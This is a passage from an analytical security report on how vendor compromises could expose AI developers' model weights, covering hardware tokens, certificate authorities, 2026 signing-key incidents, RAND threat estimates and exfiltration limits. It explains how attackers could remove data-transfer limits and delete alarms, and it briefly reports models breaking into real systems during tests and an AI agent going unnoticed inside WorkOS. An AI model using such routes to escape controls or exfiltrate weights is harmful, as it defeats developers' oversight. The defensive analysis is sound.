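The equipment cost about €10,000, plus about €30,000 for a better oscilloscope that Roche used on the YubiKey but thinks was unnecessary. A similar attack in 2021 on Google's Titan key, which had a chip from another supplier, NXP, needed about ten hours with the token. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group captured the same signals as Roche in two weeks with a home-made probe, but ran out of time before recovering a private key. Many attackers could therefore get the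 equipment. Getting the right person's key and returning it undamaged is harder, and some models are difficult to open without breaking them.

An ordinary criminal would probably find phishing easier than attacking a hardware key. An intelligence service that knew which researcher could reach model weights might consider the attack worth the trouble, for example if the researcher left the key in a hotel room. Roche still advises people to keep using affected keys, because they stop phishing, which is far more common.

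The flaw affects YubiKey 5 series keys with firmware older than version 5.7, which Yubico began shipping on 21 May 2024. *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (Yubico, 2024) rates it as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10. Yubico does not allow firmware updates, arguing that they could introduce new vulnerabilities, so owners can remove the flaw only by buying new keys. The company did not offer a replacement programme. The policy also prevents an attacker inside Yubico from sending malicious firmware to keys already in use, as an attacker inside an endpoint agent's vendor might do to laptops. This seems a good trade-off for a device that costs little to replace. An AI developer with thousands of old keys could start by replacing those held by the people who administer its storage and login systems.

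Yubico has since replaced Infineon's library with its own, partly to depend less on suppliers. Customers now have to trust Yubico's code, and they may not learn much about it from certification. The flaw in Infineon's library went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations under a leading certification scheme. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2025-02* (2025) disclosed a mistake in a different part of the firmware. Under the newer version of a PIN protocol, keys checked only 16 bytes of a signature that should have been 32 bytes long. Yubico rated the mistake low severity, at 2.2.

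An earlier flaw in Infineon's library, known as ROCA, caused a wider problem in 2017. It produced weak RSA keys (a type of key that shares its name with the company behind SecurID), so an attacker could work out the private key from the public one without touching the device. Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* reports that the flaw affected security chips in millions of computers, as well as smart cards and tokens from several makers. On the YubiKey 4, it weakened some smart-card and encryption functions but not FIDO logins. A similar flaw in FIDO keys could be almost as damaging as the SecurID theft, because an attacker could use the public keys stored by an identity provider to imitate its users' tokens.

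EUCLEAK also affected more than one brand. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) confirms that it affected the iShield Key 1, and Roche demonstrated it on a Feitian smart card. A developer that buys backup keys from a second maker may therefore get the same flaw in both sets unless it asks which chip and library the keys use.

### Enrolment, lost keys and the help desk

A login with a hardware token shows that the person has a token registered earlier, but the company has to make sure that the right person registered it. A new employee has no registered token on the first day, so the company must rely on something else, such as a temporary password or an identity check at the office. An attacker who gets past that step can register a genuine YubiKey bought from any shop. Attestation will not reveal the problem because it usually identifies the token's model, not its owner.

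When an employee loses a key, often while travelling or with urgent work to finish, the help desk has to decide whether the caller is really that employee. An attacker exploiting EUCLEAK has to travel to the victim, take the key and return it unnoticed, but deceiving a help desk may take only a phone and a few facts about the employee. Attackers got into Okta administrator accounts this way before the casino hacks of 2023.

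Yubico recommends keeping a backup key and promptly canceling any lost key. An employee with two keys can use the second to register a replacement, without asking the help desk to bypass the login. Losing both should be rare enough that the company can insist on an office visit or a video call with the employee's manager. Yubico also suggests shorter login sessions, because people who use their keys often will notice sooner that one is missing.

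Some companies accept a texted code when an employee doesn't have their key. Phishers can exploit that option too, so employees who normally use a key are no better protected than they would be with codes alone. Cloudflare did not use codes, so its attackers had no weaker login method to use.

Little is public about how AI developers manage hardware login tokens. In 2024, SC Media listed Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon among the companies that use YubiKeys to secure employee accounts, and Yubico says OpenAI uses them too. Neither explains how employees who lose a key regain access. Outsiders could judge the security of these logins better from that than from the brand of key.

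A developer could require a second person's approval and a one-day wait before a new key works for any of the few employees who can change access to model weights. The delay would give the real account holder time to see an alert and object. It could also lock out an administrator during an outage, so the developer would need an emergency account, with its key in a safe and an alarm on every login.

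## Certificates and code signing

A FIDO2 key relies on the browser to identify the website, and the browser relies on the site's certificate. If an attacker had a false certificate for the login page's real address and could redirect an employee's traffic, they could relay the login between the employee and the real page. The key would sign the challenge as usual, and the attacker could keep the resulting session token. Companies also use certificates to control which servers may join a cluster and which programs a laptop will open without a warning.

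### The chain from a root to a website, machine or program

A certificate authority starts with a root key, which it normally keeps offline in a guarded room. Browser and operating system makers include a list of the roots they accept in their products. The authority uses its root to sign certificates for a few intermediate authorities, which use their own keys to sign website certificates day to day.

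When a browser connects to a site, the site sends its own certificate and the intermediate's. The browser follows the signatures up to a root on its list of trusted roots and checks the site's name and the expiry date. The site must also prove that it holds the private key matching its certificate, so an attacker who copies only the certificate cannot use it to impersonate the site.

Garrett points out in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that a thief who steals one site's private key can imitate only that site, but a thief with an intermediate certificate authority's key can sign certificates for any domain. Browsers generally accept a certificate for any website from any authority on their list. An AI developer's login page therefore depends on dozens of authorities, most of which the developer has never dealt with.

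A company that runs a private certificate authority creates its own root certificate and installs it on its own machines. Many companies use a cloud vendor's service that stores the signing key and signs certificates on request. Anyone who takes over the company's cloud account may be able to request certificates. Code signing uses a similar chain of certificates, but the certificate names a software company instead of a website.

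| Certificate | Who accepts it | What an attacker gains from a false or stolen one | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Browsers and most other software | A convincing copy of a website, such as a login page | A way to redirect visitors |
| Private | Machines set up to accept the company's root | A place among the company's servers, sometimes as an administrator | A connection to the internal network |
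| Code-signing | Windows, macOS and other operating systems | Malware that appears to come from a known company | A way to get people to install it |

Servers in a training cluster typically accept only certificates that lead back to the company's private root, so a false public certificate is not enough to connect to them. A server follows the certificate's signatures back to a root and refuses the connection if that root is not on its list. This protection fails if an engineer leaves a program on default settings that also accept the standard list of public roots.

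The private certificate authority offers a much more direct route to the model weights. Kubernetes, which OpenAI used for its research servers in 2024, can accept a certificate from the cluster's own authority as a login, and that login can carry administrator rights. Kubernetes does not check whether such a certificate has been revoked, so a company that lost control of the authority's key would have to replace the authority. In a managed Kubernetes service, the cloud provider usually holds that key.

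### DigiNotar

In 2011, an intruder used DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to spy on people in Iran. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the final report of the investigation by the security firm Fox-IT. The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, reached the protected part of the network on 1 July by tunnelling through other machines, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

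DigiNotar kept its private keys in a separate hardware module, and an employee had to activate each key with a smartcard. But DigiNotar could not produce records of when staff had used most of the cards, and traces of automatic signing suggest that some keys were active during the break-in. The intruder controlled all eight servers that sent requests to the module, so they could use an active key without stealing it.

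A routine check on 19 July found 128 false certificates, which DigiNotar cancelled at once. Fox-IT's *Interim Report* lists another 129 for the next day and 75 more for 27 July. DigiNotar believed it had contained the intrusion and did not warn the public, but it had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites.

For weeks, attackers used that certificate to intercept traffic meant for Google, probably by planting false entries in the system that translates website names into numeric addresses. They may have read the traffic and collected passwords. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the sampled addresses outside Iran belonged to privacy services such as Tor, which people in Iran could have been using. The attack became public on 28 August, after Chrome warned an Iranian user about the certificate. Chrome had a built-in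 list of the authorities Google used for its own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates, but there may have been more, because the intruder had altered DigiNotar's logs, which were stored on servers the intruder controlled. The intruder could also have issued certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Nobody could reliably tell genuine certificates from false ones, so Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped accepting any DigiNotar certificates, as CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)* describes.

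This was awkward for the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar certificates for many of its services. The government put its own director in charge of the company's operations on 3 September and persuaded Microsoft to delay the block in the Netherlands while it found replacements. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September, just over three weeks after the attack became public.

Fox-IT concluded that the attack was meant to spy on Iranians, which fits the choice of victims much better than the hacker's claim that it was revenge on the Dutch government over the Srebrenica massacre of 1995. A government could use the same method against an AI developer's employee travelling in its territory, where it can easily redirect traffic. This would be harder at the developer's own offices.

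### Public logs and rejected authorities

After the DigiNotar breach, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record new website certificates. The certificate authority submits each certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed receipt. Chrome and Safari have required these receipts since 2018, so an attacker normally has to publish a false certificate for it to work in those browsers. Outsiders can check that a log's operator has not removed an entry.

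The logs don't prevent false certificates, but a company can find one quickly if it searches the logs for its own names. In 2025, Cloudflare admitted that it had overlooked certificates that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued without permission for one of Cloudflare's best-known services. Some had been in the logs for more than a year. Private certificates usually don't appear in these logs, so a developer needs its own record of what its private authority has signed.

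Browser makers can also reject a certificate authority that has not been breached. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large issuer that had repeatedly broken industry rules. Certificates Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired, which gave its customers time to find another supplier.

A security researcher reported to Google that somebody had compromised the private keys of eight intermediate certificate authorities belonging to eMudhra, an Indian issuer. Google acted to protect Chrome and Android users from the compromised certificates. Garrett cites the case to show why these keys need strong protection. Any site that depended on one of those intermediates would have needed a new certificate quickly, even if its own key was safe.

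An AI developer in that position would face an outage rather than a theft. Employees might be unable to open the login page, and so unable to reach the tools they needed to fix the problem. An engineer rushing to restore access might turn off certificate checks, which would give an attacker an opening. A developer can avoid most of this by keeping an account with a second issuer and using software that replaces certificates automatically.

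### OpenAI's signing certificates

In 2013, the security vendor Bit9 disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its certificates and used it to sign malware. But in OpenAI's two incidents in 2026, attackers got in through open-source code.

The first involved Axios, a free library that programs use to send web requests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers took over its maintainer's account and published two malicious versions, and that Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) confirms that on 31 March the company's automated process for signing Mac apps downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions. The process had access to the certificate used to sign ChatGPT Desktop, two Codex programs and the Atlas browser.

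OpenAI concluded that the malicious code probably did not get the certificate, partly because of when the code ran and when the process loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until 8 May to update. It blamed its own settings, which did not require a fixed version of a component or a waiting period for new packages. LiteLLM had made a similar mistake with the Trivy scanner a week earlier.

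On 11 May, three days after the deadline for Mac users, a self-spreading program called Mini Shai-Hulud hit TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building websites. The worm published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to VentureBeat (2026). It had hijacked TanStack's release system, so the packages carried valid proof that they came from TanStack. Wiz blamed TeamPCP, the group behind the malicious version of Trivy.

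According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), the malware reached two employees' devices, and the attackers accessed some of the internal code repositories that those employees could open. They copied a limited amount of credential material. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS, Windows and Android apps. OpenAI does not say whether the attackers copied the signing keys, but it replaced the certificates as a precaution.

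OpenAI found no malware signed with its certificates, no changes to its published apps and no later use of the stolen credentials. It also found no sign that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property. These are the company's own findings, although it hired an outside forensics firm to help.

Evidence of whether a stolen signing key was misused is best for Mac apps, because Apple scans Mac software distributed outside its store and records its approval, a process it calls notarisation. OpenAI checked the approvals under its old certificates for anything unexpected. A thief with a Windows signing key can sign a program without going through Microsoft, so there may be no central record to check.

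OpenAI re-signed all its apps. Windows and iOS users did not need to act, but Mac users had to update by 12 June, when OpenAI planned to fully revoke the old certificate. After that, macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with it. This was the second forced update for Mac users in about two months. The certificate OpenAI was replacing had itself replaced the one exposed through Axios.

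OpenAI's decision to wait a month before cancelling a certificate that thieves might have seems reasonable for Macs. Cancelling it at once could have stopped people from opening genuine apps. OpenAI had already arranged to block new notarisations under the certificate, so macOS would have blocked a fake app unless the user deliberately bypassed the warning. OpenAI also promised to cancel the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

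OpenAI began introducing a waiting period for new packages after the Axios incident, but the two devices did not yet have it. Even a one-day wait would probably have protected them, because the security firm StepSecurity detected the TanStack attack within 20 minutes.

A fake ChatGPT app would mainly threaten OpenAI's customers, though a fake Codex could also fool an engineer at an AI developer. The other credentials in the repositories were probably a greater danger to model weights, since one of them might have given access to a cloud account. OpenAI replaced all credentials across the affected repositories.

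A company can keep its signing keys in a hardware module instead of a repository, which makes it harder for an intruder to steal a key and use it later. But an intruder who controls the system that sends requests to the module may still be able to get signatures from it, as happened at DigiNotar.

### The December 2026 warnings

In December 2026, officials warned of discoveries that might eventually let an attacker use mathematics to forge signatures, without having to break into a company as DigiNotar's intruder did.

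Most certificates use RSA or elliptic-curve algorithms, which are safe only as long as nobody can calculate a private key from the public one. Large quantum computers could break these algorithms, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved post-quantum replacements, including ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys.

On 2 December, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms.

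Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, but did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. Whitehouse also said it was separate from research that Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards.

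NIST (2026) responded to the Anthropic research on 3 December, saying it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urging organisations to adopt them faster. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement names no algorithms and does not seem to address the private discoveries. NIST's confidence is therefore reassuring about the post-quantum standards, but not about the certificates in use today.

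In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), an outside expert who maintains a widely used cryptography library, suspects that the discoveries affect 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, one of the most common. The NSA told operators to look for these curves but accepted larger ones and RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda also thinks the attack works on ordinary computers, since the NSA did not mention any breakthrough in building quantum computers.

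Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA had recommended the same larger curves and RSA sizes before. But the NSA allows 2,048-bit RSA where older systems need it and makes no such exception for P-256. Garrett finds this odd, because experts had considered P-256 the stronger of the two. One innocent explanation is that some old systems can use only 2,048-bit RSA, while systems that support P-256 can also use a larger curve.

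Google's response is harder to explain that way. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop accepting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Chrome will still accept 2,048-bit RSA keys from intermediate authorities, Garrett notes, and P-256 keys for individual websites. Google's policy and the NSA's list together make a weakness in P-256 fairly likely. They do not show how much an attack would cost, and experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

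### Changing the algorithm

If someone could affordably calculate private keys from P-256 public keys, they could sign certificates for any website without entering a certificate authority's network, because the authority's public key is in a certificate that anyone can download. Certificate Transparency might not reveal the forged certificates, because most log operators also sign their receipts with P-256 keys, so the attacker could forge those receipts too.

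How much work a website must do to switch can depend on which authority issued its certificate. A website whose chain includes a P-256 authority key needs a new certificate before Chrome's deadline, or its visitors will see a full-page warning. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) explains that Let's Encrypt's elliptic-curve authorities already use 384-bit keys, while Google Trust Services now steers customers away from one of its roots.

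An AI developer can change the algorithm behind its private certificates without waiting for browser makers. Valsorda advises moving them to ML-DSA or, if that is not yet possible, to a larger elliptic curve or 3,072-bit RSA. If a cloud vendor runs the private certificate authority, the vendor has to support the new algorithm first. The developer also has to remove the old root certificate from every server, because an attacker could still use a forged certificate on any machine that trusts the old root.

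Hardware is slower to change. Many companies keep each computer's private key in a security chip called a TPM, and Garrett writes that most chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. These chips take much longer to produce RSA signatures, which matters if a server needs one for every connection. Moving to a stronger key might mean storing it on disk, where malware could copy it. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the weaker key in the chip is still the safer choice, but nobody outside the secret discussions knows how much it costs.

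Hardware login tokens mostly use P-256 too, so an attacker who obtained an identity provider's stored public keys could imitate its users' tokens. YubiKeys can't be updated, so a developer might have to replace thousands of them. During a rushed re-registration, impostors would have a good pretext for calling the help desk.

If an operating system rejected every old code signature, many harmless older programs would stop working, as OpenAI's Mac apps would have done on a smaller scale. But if it kept accepting them all, an attacker could forge one. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), NIST's transition report, covers code signing and machine logins as well as encryption. Ivezic (2026) explains in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the NIST report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030. NIST now plans a faster timetable.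 Soghoian worries that a rushed change could take important systems down.

Protecting encrypted traffic is more urgent than replacing certificates in one respect, because an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it once an attack becomes practical. A developer can replace certificates later, since an attacker cannot use a signature forged next year to log in today. The recorded traffic could include model weights moving between data centres, although the model might be out of date by the time an attacker can decrypt them. Valsorda recommends starting with encrypted connections and using ML-KEM, which is already widely available. For an AI developer, the links that carry weights are a sensible place to begin.

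## Which vendor compromises could reach model weights

Encrypting the links between data centres protects model weights only while they travel. Most vendor breaches so far would have threatened the weights in other ways, through a forged login, a program on a server or a change to the code that reads them. How much such a breach matters to an AI developer depends on which obstacles the attacker would still face and who could get past them.

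### RAND's attackers and attack routes

RAND's 2024 study listed 38 attack vectors, or techniques that could bring a thief closer to the weights. It also divided attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation. An amateur has a few days and up to $1,000, and a professional hacker working opportunistically has a few weeks and up to $10,000. A criminal syndicate has ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. RAND puts insiders, who have less money but more access, in the same class as syndicates because a strong defence against them takes a comparable investment. A routine operation by a leading state agency has about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

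RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) match these classes. A developer at SL1 can probably stop an amateur, one at SL3 can probably stop a syndicate or an insider, and one at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5.

With help from the experts it interviewed, RAND estimated how likely an attacker in each class would be to succeed with each technique. These are the techniques that most directly involve vendors:

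| Technique | Amateur | Professional | Syndicate or insider | Routine state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking services or equipment the developer uses | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Attacking outside code that the developer builds into its own | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Attacking vendors that hold the developer's information | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
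| Exploiting faulty code in the access control system | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Stealing a secret that undermines a login or certificate system | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Bribing someone | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if several hard steps remained, so these figures are not the chances of stealing a model. RAND also assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, and leading developers should do better than that.

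But each figure is for a single operation, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. Repeated attacks on one vendor are not independent, since a single fix may stop them all, but an attacker can target the developer's many other vendors. The experts also disagreed widely about supply chain attacks, so the percentages are rough.

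RAND's experts thought attackers would have more success through a vendor's products than through a vendor that only holds information. Code running on the right server might bring an attacker closer to the weights, but a stolen sales record or support file rarely does. The thieves at Okta, Drift and ConnectWise nevertheless all took secrets that the vendor was holding.

The low figures for stealing a login secret are less reassuring than they look. RAND lists Storm-0558's use of a stolen Microsoft key as an attack on a service the victims used, so the categories overlap. Its examples also include the 2022 breach of Okta, in which Lapsus$, a loosely organised group with some teenage members, got in through one of Okta's suppliers.

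RAND's estimates date from 2024, and AI tools have since made some attacks cheaper. The three researchers who got into OpenAI's code repository in July 2026 spent less than $3,000 on AI models for their whole campaign, well within the budget RAND assumed for a single professional. In RAND's newer study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), experts considered software supply chain attacks feasible even for amateurs. That study is about stealing a developer's ideas, which is easier than stealing its weights, so the two sets of estimates are not directly comparable. Still, a developer should be wary of assuming that only a government could attack it through a vendor.

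### What developers say protects the weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. A second person must approve access to the weights. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and controls which software can run on employees' machines. In 2024, OpenAI described research systems that required similar approvals and blocked outgoing traffic except to listed destinations.

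Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its network would still help if the attacker controlled an allowed destination, such as the cloud of an endpoint agent's vendor.

Confidential computing, the approach behind the future hardware that OpenAI described in 2024, is a further safeguard. In RAND's version, only a protected part of the processor can decrypt the weights, and it runs only audited, signed code that can output the model's answers but not its weights. An attacker who controlled the server's endpoint agent, or the cloud account the server ran in, would find only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that developers should adopt the technology, but in mid-2024 the GPU version was not ready for production and did not protect against physical attacks. Developers would also depend on the chip maker, because they would have to trust the chip to keep the decryption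 key secret.

Anthropic's safety policy shows that a security commitment may cover only some attackers. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised to check that its safeguards gave a high degree of protection against "non-state attackers" trying to steal weights. A post on the forum LessWrong quotes the list of attackers covered, which included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and employees. The list also included state programmes, but only those that use broad, untargeted techniques. It would cover the criminals behind the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, but probably not the Russian hackers who picked their victims from among SolarWinds customers.

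On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also widened its exclusion of insiders. It had excluded only those who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, but now it excluded all who were either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

It is unclear whether a vendor's employee counts as an insider. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy must cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic probably cannot stop them because such companies run the data centres it uses. The post rejects the possible reply that data centre staff are insiders and that the policy therefore excludes the sophisticated ones. It says that "insiders" plainly means Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors, and that a wider definition would contradict other parts of the policy.

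The narrower reading is closer to how people normally use the word, but it makes Anthropic's promise much harder to keep, because the company cannot vet or monitor its cloud providers' staff as it can its own. The same question would arise if a criminal group bribed an employee of an endpoint agent vendor, as hackers claimed to have done at CrowdStrike.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the 2025 exclusions may no longer apply. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post from the research organisation GovAI, call the new version the most significant update so far. Anthropic also covers weight security in an appendix to its regular risk reports. The growing ability of its models to carry out cyberattacks, which makes the weights harder to protect, was a main reason for changes to that appendix in August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),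 a blogger's analysis.

### How long a model takes to copy

The size of the weights gives a developer time to notice a theft, provided something slows the transfer. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, could send one terabyte in about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take about nine days.

But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in 4 bits instead of the 16 that many developers use. Modern models also often consist of many specialised parts, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink a one-terabyte model to about 63 gigabytes.

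| Limit on outgoing data | Whole model (1 terabyte) | Reduced copy (63 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 50 researchers, 1 gigabyte each per month | 20 months | 5 weeks |
| 5% of the model's size per year | 20 years | 15 months |

Making the smaller copy takes some work inside the developer's systems. An attacker who controls a program on an inference server could do this. An attacker with only a stolen storage login would have to download the weights in their saved form, but could still take just part of the file.

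The last two limits in the table are RAND's suggestions. The 5% limit is part of SL4, and the monthly allowance is for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. RAND also suggests keeping the output from this kind of work below 1% of the model's size per year, but 50 researchers with an allowance of one gigabyte each per month could together take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model.

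The allowance also depends on the identity provider. A thief with one researcher's stolen session would need more than five years to take the reduced copy, but an attacker who could log in as all 50 researchers would need about five weeks.

Slowing a transfer helps only if someone notices it in time. In 2023, Okta took 14 days to discover that an intruder had downloaded its customers' files, and WorkOS missed an AI agent in its systems for five days. A developer that took as long as Okta to notice a theft would lose the whole model even at 10 megabits per second. BeyondTrust and Cloudflare found the intruders in their Okta accounts much faster, and would probably have had time to stop such a transfer.

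RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm it. Part of the difficulty is that a popular model sends out a lot of data in normal use. A service producing a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would send out a terabyte in roughly three days, so the developer could not limit the whole service to 5% of the model's size per year. It could limit each server separately and check that the output looks like text, but a patient attacker could divide the weights among many servers.

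Developers also need to copy complete models quickly when they open a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy. An attacker who could forge the approvers' logins might be able to send a copy by this fast route and avoid the limit.

### Which vendors could switch off the limit

If a developer limits the sending of weights out of its systems through a setting in its cloud account, the cloud provider and anyone who logs in as the account's administrator can change that limit. An attacker who controlled the identity provider could therefore both request the weights and remove the limit. If the same administrator also managed the security logs, the attacker could delete any alarm this raised.

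An endpoint agent on an inference server cannot change a limit that a separate network device enforces. It could hide suspicious activity on the server itself, but the network's records would still show the extra traffic. An agent on a network administrator's laptop is more dangerous, because an attacker could use the administrator's session to change the device's settings.

Inside a Kubernetes cluster, software such as Cilium controls which programs may exchange data. An attacker who compromised the developer's private certificate authority could forge an administrator certificate and change those rules. Public certificate authorities and hardware token makers have no direct control over the limit or the alarm. Compromising one could only help an attacker get an administrator's login, and the attacker would still have to get past any other checks on that login.

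For SL4, RAND recommends enforcing the data-transfer limit in hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry much data, so that no vendor can raise it remotely. It also recommends sending logs over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder cannot edit them. These measures are expensive and inconvenient, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not offer this much isolation.

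Limits also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that classified government networks, which should be cut off from the internet, unintentionally communicated with it about 300 times a year. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a mistake in the settings of an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access. No weights were stolen, but the case shows why developers should test a vendor's isolation themselves.

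### Ranking the vendors

The table below ranks vendors by how exposed the weights would be if an attacker controlled the vendor's product or service, not by how likely a breach is. The attacker class is the least capable one that could plausibly carry out the breach, judging from the precedents and RAND's estimates.

| Vendor | What the attacker gains | What still protects the weights | Closest precedent | Attacker needed |
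|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider that also runs staff logins | Control of storage, servers and network settings | Only safeguards outside the provider's control | Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Routine state operation, or one very good researcher |
| Endpoint agent on servers that read weights | Decrypted weights | Limits on outgoing data | SolarWinds, 2020 | Routine state operation |
| Separate identity provider | Logins as researchers and approvers | The cloud account's own checks; limits on outgoing data | Okta, 2023 | Syndicate for stolen sessions, state for a signing key |
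| Private certificate service | Administrator access to a training cluster | The need for an internal connection; limits on outgoing data | DigiNotar, 2011, a public authority | Routine state operation |
| Scanner or outside code in the build system | Cloud keys; a way to change the developer's code | Narrow permissions; code review; limits on outgoing data | Trivy and LiteLLM, 2026 | Syndicate |
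| Endpoint agent or remote support tool on laptops | Whatever the employee can open | Second-person approval; limits on outgoing data | BeyondTrust and the US Treasury, 2024 | Routine state operation |
| Connected application or login broker | Messages, records, sometimes code | Separate access to weight storage; approvals; limits on outgoing data | OpenAI's help forum, 2026 | Professional |
| Maker of tokens that display codes | Employees' login codes | PINs; approvals; limits on outgoing data | RSA, 2011 | Routine state operation |
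| Public certificate authority | A convincing copy of a login page | The need to redirect traffic; approvals; limits on outgoing data | DigiNotar, 2011 | Routine state operation |

There is a strong case for ranking the cloud provider first, because it stores the weights, enforces many of the limits and, if it also runs staff logins, decides who counts as an administrator. Microsoft had all of these roles for OpenAI's research systems in 2024. It is harder to judge how capable an attacker would need to be. Mollema found the Entra ID flaw without a state's resources, but a large cloud provider usually fixes such flaws before anyone is known to have used them.

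Endpoint agents rank second, but only if the developer installs them on servers that read the weights. Outsiders don't know which developers do this. If the agents run only on the developer's laptops, the danger is much smaller.

The order in the middle of the table is mostly a matter of judgement. A separate identity provider ranks above the build system because an attacker could use its logins to get around the approval rules as well as to open the storage. But if a developer's build system holds a permanent key to the weights, a scanner that can read that key is more dangerous than the identity provider. A connected application normally ranks low, but a backup product with administrator rights over the cloud account, like the one ConnectWise ran, belongs near the top.

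A ranking by likelihood would look quite different. Criminals have repeatedly attacked open-source components and connected applications, but nobody has publicly documented a hostile update through an endpoint agent like CrowdStrike's. A developer with limited time should probably start by ensuring that no key in its build system can open the weight storage, which takes little work and protects against an attack that is already common. Reducing the cloud administrators' powers takes longer but protects against the worst outcome.

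Hardware tokens that use passkeys do not appear in the table because their makers hold no customer secrets.

### How far known incidents got

Incidents at AI developers have been much less severe than this worst outcome, but they differ in what the intruder obtained. In the Mythos Preview incident of April 2026, the contractors could query the model, but they had no copy of it, and Anthropic could revoke their access.

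Unauthorized use of a model can still be harmful, particularly if its safeguards are missing. The Next Web reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. A user can also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. RAND estimated that a criminal syndicate would have a 20–40% chance of making useful progress this way. The imitation would usually be weaker than the original, and collecting enough answers might attract attention.

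In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Public accounts do not establish how the hacker got in, so the case is not evidence for or against any type of vendor. The TanStack attackers went somewhat further in May 2026 and copied credentials from OpenAI's code repositories, though the company found no sign that the attackers had used them.

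A competitor who stole the latest AI methods could save a lot of time and money without stealing a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent the theft of methods, because even under RAND's 5% limit, a 30-kilobyte design document could leave in about 20 seconds.

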